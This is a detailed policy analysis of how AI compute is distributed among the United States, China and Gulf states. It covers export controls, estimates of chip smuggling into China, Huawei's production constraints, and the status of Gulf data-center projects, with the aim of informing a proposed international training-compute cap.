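*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms in 2027 would double, from 6 to 12, if Washington strictly enforced limits on remote access and smuggling and stopped licensing H200 exports to China. If the American stock is the same in both cases, these measures would cut the compute available to Chinese firms that year by about half.

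These powers were not designed for a training cap. The November rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Malaysian or Emirati developer could train a model of any size without falling under its provisions on Chinese customers. Washington could in principle write a similar rule making licences conditional on respecting the cap. Such a rule would work best on chips that buyers still want, because a company that expects no more American hardware has little to lose by breaking the conditions on what it already has.

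Legal powers also have no effect until officials use them. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, on its list of companies subject to special export restrictions. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused the investigation and delayed the listing for months, despite pressure from other officials to act.

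### The largest sites

The biggest American data centers are now far larger than any cluster the treaty drafters had in mind when they wrote about hidden chips. Epoch AI lists these as the five largest by computing power:

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
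| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity. It has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with roughly 1,240 at Abilene, because much of it runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent chips.

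The order of the list is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives each power estimate about an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or roughly 890 to 1,740 megawatts for Colossus 2. The sites also change quickly. At the start of November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

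One such site has enough compute to exceed any of the proposed caps. If all of Colossus 2 could work on a single training run at half its rated speed, it would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 16 days. In practice, its owner divides it among several users and tasks, so a run of that size would take longer.

American compute is only moderately concentrated by site. The five sites above total about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. If 72 percent of the 39 million sold by September 2026 went to the United States, the country has about 28 million, and the five largest sites hold around 17 percent of that. Epoch AI tracks 99 large data centers, most of them American, with 15 in Texas and 7 each in Ohio and Virginia. Its database covers less than half of the world's compute, so inspecting only the best-known sites would miss most of the chips.

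The concentration by company is much more useful to a regulator, because a government with authority over just five companies would reach most of the world's AI compute. All five have their headquarters in the United States. The government would have to regulate the compute these companies rent out as well as the compute they use to train their own models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran systems such as those that choose posts for Instagram feeds.

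The owner of those chips, or a new tenant, could switch them to training a large model. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) from its direct competitor xAI.

### A coalition without the United States

If every country except the United States joined a treaty, the parties would host about 28 percent of the world's AI compute, or roughly 11 million of 39 million H100-equivalents. This is an upper limit, because it includes China, the Gulf states and all the American-owned chips on the parties' territory. The share is falling, since those countries together received only 22 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

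No plausible error in the data would turn the 28 percent of compute outside the United States into a majority. More than 8 million of the H100-equivalents that the customs method places in the United States would have to be somewhere else, which is over five times Epoch AI's high estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A coalition without the United States would leave about 28 million H100-equivalents outside the cap, including all five of the sites listed above.

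## China's imported, smuggled and home-made chips

China has more AI compute than any country except the United States. Published estimates for the end of 2025 range from 1.1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly because analysts counted different things. Chinese developers get their compute from four sources: legal imports, chips that Chinese companies design, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in other countries.

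### From 5 percent of world compute to 15 percent

The lowest figure, 1.12 million H100-equivalents, comes from Epoch AI's chip owners dataset. It covers only the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold legally to Chinese companies, plus Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk counted the same two groups and got 1.16 million, which isn't much of a check, because it took most of the sales numbers from Epoch AI. Adding the missing sources one at a time roughly triples China's share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then:

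| Source | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Running total | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.12 million | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 0.66 million | 1.78 million | 9% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers (ChinaTalk) | 0.20 million | 1.98 million | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk's median) | 1.03 million | 3.01 million | 15% |

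The world total already includes smuggled chips as Nvidia sales, so smuggling only moves them from another country's share to China's. Chips from smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, add slightly to the total because Epoch AI's sales data don't include them.

The third row is the most useful for a treaty because it approximates the compute located in China. It also fits the customs method's estimate of about 10 percent for China. The rented chips are in Malaysia and elsewhere, so they belong in those countries' totals.

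ChinaTalk's own total, including rented chips, is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article reached nearly the same number by working backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11 percent, but this doesn't confirm the 10 percent estimate. It uses the same Epoch AI ownership data that yield 5.5 percent in the table, and its figure is higher because it measures compute in gigawatts, which gives more weight to less efficient chips.

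### Legal imports and the stalled H200 trade

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and Washington later restricted those too. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the rules tightened in October 2023, then about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. The H800 was an H100 with slower connections to other chips, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, while an H20 counts as about 0.15.

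China's legal imports, including older A100s and a few AMD chips, total about 460,000 H100-equivalents. This is the most reliable part of China's total because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range is only 395,000 to 570,000.

Legal imports could have grown greatly in 2026. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has faster memory. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that three million H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could otherwise make annually until 2028 or 2029.

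Nothing like that happened, mainly because Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August, Beijing let in the first chips under case-by-case import licences. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

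AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that shipments had ended and none were planned, but did not explain why. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 in Hong Kong were waiting for Beijing's approval.

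Those figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have booked the other sales in a different quarter or country, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. Whether the chips are in Hong Kong matters for a treaty because Hong Kong is part of China. If they are, they would raise China's hosted compute by nearly a third over the end-2025 total in the table.

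### The evidence for smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most thorough public estimate of smuggling. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of the compute in China.

Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate uses evidence of "diversion", meaning chips that leave the legitimate supply chain, and the other uses evidence of "resale", meaning chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

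In one of the two cases that provide most of the evidence of diversion, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest that most of the $2.5 billion worth did.

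The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that the US government has since put on its restricted list. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's data centers. The missing 50,000 chips amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, though nobody has shown that they went to China. Together the two cases make up 89 percent of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

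Resale is fairly easy to observe because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling these chips. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, when American rules blocked sales of the H20.

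### How the smuggling model works

To estimate diversion, the model discounts the allegations for errors and then scales them up for undetected cases. It assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate and that investigators or journalists have found about 25 percent of all diversion. The 25 percent figure is close to a guess, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

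A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with 30,000 H100-equivalents from the smaller cases:

(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100-equivalents in detected cases

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 in all

The smuggling estimate would be 1.5 million if the detection rate were 10 percent and 190,000 if it were 80 percent. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection accounts for nearly all of the spread.

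The resale side multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers and between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that dealers handle about 82 percent of the trade, while the final buyers arrange the rest themselves:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

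117,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips smuggled in 2024

The ranges for 2025 are wider, partly to allow for a few very large dealers during the H20 ban. Over both years, the median resale estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because court documents contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging draws from such distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two estimates don't share errors. Some cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range.

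### Three estimates with a common ancestor

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave the first detailed estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. It put the 2024 total at about 140,000, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on this estimate.

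| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 103,000 | not covered | not covered | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

All the figures in the table are H100-equivalents. The CNAS number is lower than its chip count because Epoch AI, which did the conversion, adjusted for the older A100s among them. ChinaTalk treated the same chips as if they were all H100s or H200s.

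The gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes more from the type of chip than from the number. ChinaTalk estimates that 378,000 chips were smuggled over the two years, and Epoch AI estimates 466,000. But Epoch AI also assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with the compute of around 2.5 H100s. It cites the Financial Times investigation and the Supermicro indictment for that assumption, so its higher figure seems better supported.

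The three estimates share a method and much of their evidence, so their overlap is only weak confirmation. They can also change quickly, as when news of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

### The route through Malaysia

Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. If the whole gap was hardware like Supermicro's, which had 141,000 H100-equivalents for $2.5 billion, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is over a quarter of Epoch AI's median, through Malaysia alone. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and some may be the ones missing from Megaspeed, so this figure can't simply be added to the others.

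Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese trade data cited in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Much of this was for data centers in Malaysia, so the increase alone is weak evidence of smuggling. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export American high-performance chips or move them through the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025).

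Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, or about 500 chips at $25,000 each. C4ADS counted only shipments whose paperwork named the chips, and smugglers have good reason to omit the name.

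### Home-made chips with foreign parts

Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents by the time of ChinaTalk's count, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for 78 percent of that total. Alibaba is second, with about 470,000 chips that amount to 70,500 H100-equivalents.

Many of China's home-made AI chips contain foreign parts. An AI chip combines logic dies, the silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American controls. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the United States restricted memory exports in December 2024.

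Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and to use up the memory stockpile in the process. About 1.07 million of them are the new Ascend 950, which has half the arithmetic speed of an H100, and the other 430,000 are 910Cs:

1,070,000 × 0.5 = 535,000

430,000 × 0.8 = 344,000

535,000 + 344,000 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia's output for the year is about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

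### What holds Huawei back

Memory is the tightest constraint. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use slower memory that China can make in quantity. These chips are suited to reading a user's prompt but are slow at generating the answer. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

China's manufacturing process is also well behind. American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

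Then there is yield, the fraction of chips that work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported yields below 50 percent at SMIC and about 90 percent at TSMC for a comparable process. Yield falls exponentially with the size of a die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of small phone chips, at 137 square millimetres, come out working. The same density of defects would have these effects on larger dies:

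665 mm² (the 910C's logic die): 0.70^(665/137) ≈ 18 percent

400 mm² (the 950's logic die): 0.70^(400/137) ≈ 35 percent

Huawei may have chosen smaller dies for the 950 because their yield is about twice as high, even though they made the chip slower than its predecessor.

### Forecasts to 2030

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would outproduce it about 200 times over in 2026 and 100 times over in 2028. Each ratio is the product of two gaps:

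2026: 73 times as much usable memory × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times as much usable memory × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

The first gap shrinks because Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and the second grows because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028 Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents a year, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

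This is better read as a low estimate than as a central forecast, because it leaves out smuggled memory and the slower Chinese memory that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms could supply it in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11 million H100-equivalents. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

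The best argument that these forecasts are too low is that earlier forecasts were too low. In December 2025 McGuire tested his conclusions against an "aggressive" assumption of 800,000 Huawei chips that year, double the highest public estimate he knew of. Epoch AI's best estimate is now 800,000. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because even under his aggressive assumptions, which rise to four million chips in 2027, Huawei's output falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

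Others object to comparing individual chips at all. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that China was "very, very close", though he was also lobbying Washington to let Nvidia sell more there. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking large numbers of them into one system. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard unit has 72. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in these large systems.

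Better systems would help a developer get more out of its chips, but they would not change China's share in the table above, because H100-equivalents already count every chip at its full rated speed. Engineers at DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, though its rated speed is nearly 80 percent of an H100's, a gap that good engineering could close.

The forecasts are much weaker beyond 2030. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the view that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after that date, because by then it might have its own advanced chipmaking machines and American companies might be short of electricity. Epoch AI also expects China to have no such machines before 2030, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

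### Horinger and other Chinese clusters

The best-documented site that runs on Huawei's chips is the company's own data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in March 2026, and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI expects 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December and 141,000 in early 2028. Analysts followed the site's construction from satellite images and treated a building as operational once the fans on its cooling towers were turning.

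In early November, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Colossus 2 has grown since, and the ratio is about 5.5 percent on the December figures. Horinger needs about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2.

Horinger is still large enough to matter under any of the proposed caps. If all of it were used for one training run at half its rated speed, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

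Training large models on Chinese chips is difficult but possible. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but Epoch AI reports that they could not complete a run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this result. If each chip were worth 0.5 to 0.8 of an H100, the cluster would equal 25,000 to 40,000 H100s.

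No public list of China's largest clusters is close to complete. Horinger has less than 5 percent of the country's compute, and much of the rest is spread among dozens of developers.

### Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad

ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips, about 1.03 million H100-equivalents with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, is the least certain of the four. The largest item is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk added other known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

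Distance doesn't seem to stop Chinese developers from using this compute for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts they can, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly only with each other, not with the developer. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on rented Nvidia chips there and take them home.

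The November 2026 US rule on remote access could shrink this source of compute considerably. It also requires foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). If the data centers comply, the US government will have much better figures than ChinaTalk's, though it may not publish them.

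### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes its own totals, which look much larger. A government speech that a reader cites beneath ChinaTalk's article puts the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, or 1.59 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The quoted figure comes without a number format, and the conversion depends heavily on which one officials used:

At 16 bits: 1.59 × 10^21 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

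At 8 bits: 1.59 × 10^21 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 0.8 million H100-equivalents

The 16-bit answer is reasonably close to the 2 million in the table, but the match could easily be chance. It is unclear which chips officials count, and they may know little about the smuggled ones.

An older national target is even less comparable. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a plan to reach 300 exaFLOP/s (3 × 10^20 FLOP/s) in 2025, measured with 32-bit numbers. AI chips are far slower in that format than in the shorter ones that developers use for training. The target also covers all of China's compute, including supercomputers and hundreds of ordinary data centers that have little to do with AI.

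### An estimate for autumn 2026

Nobody has published a component-by-component total for 2026, but the figures above allow a rough one for the compute inside China. It assumes that Huawei still supplies 80 percent of domestic output and that smuggling has continued at its 2025 rate:

Stock at the end of 2025: 1.98 million

Huawei, January to September 2026: 0.75 × 880,000 = 660,000

Other Chinese designers: 660,000 ÷ 4 = 165,000

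Smuggled chips: 0.75 × 480,000 = 360,000

Stock at the end of September 2026: about 3.2 million H100-equivalents

That is 8 percent of the projected world stock of 39 million. Including the H200s in Hong Kong would raise the total to 3.8 million, or just under 10 percent. Smuggling is the largest source of error. Epoch AI's range for smuggling up to the end of 2025 would by itself put China's share anywhere from 7 to 11 percent. Smuggling may have slowed since the authorities broke up several large operations. China's share is probably falling, because the chips it added in those nine months were only about 6 percent of the world's new supply.

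## The Gulf states and other countries that host AI chips

The United States hosts about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, China about 10 percent, and all other countries together about 18 percent. That 18 percent is about 7 million of the 39 million H100-equivalents projected for September 2026, roughly twice China's total. The other countries' share is probably falling. Countries outside the United States received 22 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, and if China received about 6 percentage points of that, the rest received 16.

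American companies may own more than half of these 7 million H100-equivalents. They have very roughly 4 million abroad, nearly all outside China because of export controls. The 4 million figure could be off by a factor of two, so their share could be anywhere from under a third to almost all of the group's compute.

Evidence on individual countries comes mostly from satellite images, company announcements and lists of data centers. The main difficulty is distinguishing existing chips from promised ones, and the gap between the two is widest in the Gulf.

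### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a first phase of 1 gigawatt and calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. The lead company is G42, an Emirati AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The Emirati government could therefore probably control the company's chips without much trouble.

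The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project that G42's subsidiary Khazna is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. As of December 2025, the first 200 megawatts were due in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

The project missed that date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, still lists the site's operating compute as zero. Epoch AI expects two buildings with 253,000 H100-equivalents to start operating in December, and the full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, to follow in early 2028.

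Even the December date is doubtful. Epoch AI's latest detailed satellite image is from November 2025, when the two buildings were partly finished. Epoch AI estimated their completion date by comparing them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late. The war with Iran began three months after that image. Until somebody reports a working cluster, a coverage estimate should count Stargate UAE as zero, while allowing for 253,000 H100-equivalents that could come online at short notice.

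The Emirates have other data centers, including at least two that belong to Amazon. The AI chips in them are probably a small fraction of what Stargate UAE is meant to hold.

### Humain's projects in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi state owns Humain, the country's counterpart to G42, through its sovereign wealth fund (the Public Investment Fund) and the oil company Aramco. Humain plans to build more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In September, Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors.

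Much less is under construction. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. Oxagon is the industrial district of Neom, the kingdom's planned new city, so this is presumably the campus described in Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius is a Dutch company that rents out AI chips.

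In October Humain also announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) says that installation of Blackwell Ultra chips was to start in the fourth quarter and the newer Vera Rubin systems were to follow in 2027. Counting every chip as a Blackwell worth 2.5 H100s gives about 68,000 H100-equivalents, and the Rubin chips should raise that total. An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

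Some Saudi capacity is already running. Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* reports that Humain is serving customers from AMD's MI355X chips, but does not give the number of chips. Combs (2026) notes in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon was also due to open a cloud region in the kingdom in 2026.

| Project | Owner | Tenant | Announced | Status in late 2026 |
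|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | 1,000 MW of a 5,000 MW campus | nothing operating on 23 November; 200 MW due in December |
| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia | Humain and DataVolt | Nebius (presumably) | 1,500 MW | first 100 MW under construction |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | Humain | an American company for 50 MW | 84 MW | first chips due in the fourth quarter |
| Humain's AMD chips | Humain | Humain's customers | undisclosed | operating |
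| Amazon's Saudi cloud region | Amazon | cloud customers | undisclosed | launch due in 2026 |

Two loans give a better idea of how much hardware Humain is actually buying. On 8 November, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks this down into $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon interprets the larger loan as a bet that power connections will replace chips as the bottleneck.

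The loans also suggest that few chips are on the way. The 25 megawatts are 0.4 percent of the 6 gigawatts that Humain plans, and would hold about 31,000 H100-equivalents if they had the same computing power per megawatt as the Stargate site in Texas. The chip loan would cover less than half of the servers and networking, which would cost about $650 million at Epoch AI's estimate of about $26 million per megawatt.

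### The terms of American licences

Both countries depend on American export licences. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's US data centers in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Neither condition limits the size of a training run.

The number of chips that the licences allow may matter more than the pace of construction. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. For Stargate UAE, the sum goes like this:

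First 200 MW: 253,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 101,000 chips

Remaining 800 MW: 2,021,000 − 253,000 = 1,768,000 H100-equivalents

1,768,000 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 18 H100-equivalents per chip

The first 200 megawatts would use up a full year's allowance. To fill the other 800 megawatts in one more year, G42 would need either chips about seven times as fast as Blackwells or a larger allowance, or American companies would have to bring in chips under their own licences. Unless one of these happens, the full gigawatt is unlikely by early 2028, even if the buildings are ready.

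Washington could also take licences away, the analyst Winter-Levy says in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, but the Gulf states have leverage too. They could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. Seizure is the most serious threat to a training cap, because taking away a licence would stop new deliveries but wouldn't affect chips already delivered.

### What the war did

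In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to the Reuters report. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

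The Emirati government has been rethinking the campus as a result. Four people told Reuters that it will probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive systems inside mountains in the north and northeast. The first phase is expected to go ahead largely as planned, with some added protection.

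It is unclear how much the war has delayed construction. G42 says that work is progressing as planned, and Reuters could not determine how the redesign would affect costs or the schedule. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that work in Abu Dhabi continued after the companies took steps to protect their staff. Stargate UAE has slipped by at least a couple of months, but ordinary construction delays could explain that, since the Ajman project was already more than a year late before the war.

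A dispersed campus would be harder to monitor under a treaty. Analysts would have more trouble estimating its size from satellite images, and inspectors can visit one large campus more easily than ten fortified ones. Underground halls would still need large power lines and somewhere to release their heat, so the Emirates probably could not hide a 100-megawatt site, but they might be able to hide a 10-megawatt one.

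### A ranking that counted plans as chips

Announced capacity has distorted at least one widely repeated ranking. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts the UAE second, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, Saudi Arabia third, with 7.2 million, and China seventh, with 400,000.

The Emirati figure cannot be right because it exceeds the world total, which was just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. TRG's numbers are also inconsistent with each other. It credits the UAE with about 188,000 chips, so each would have to be equivalent to 123 H100s, but a Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5.

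TRG took its data from Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters, which includes planned sites as well as existing ones. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* describes a status field that shows whether a cluster is operational, not yet operational or decommissioned, and a separate field for how certain its existence is. Adding up the whole list without filtering it therefore counts planned chips that may never be installed.

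Federal Reserve staff used the same list but kept the two groups apart, so their numbers can show which total TRG used. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* gives capacity in 16-bit operations per second. Dividing by 990 trillion converts it to H100-equivalents:

| Region | TRG's ranking | Existing, July 2025 | Existing and planned, to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
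| United States | 39.7 million | 1.4 million | 41.3 million |
| European Union | 2.5 million | 0.09 million | 2.6 million |
| China | 0.40 million | 0.36 million | omitted |
| Rest of the world | 36.7 million | 0.20 million | 32.6 million |

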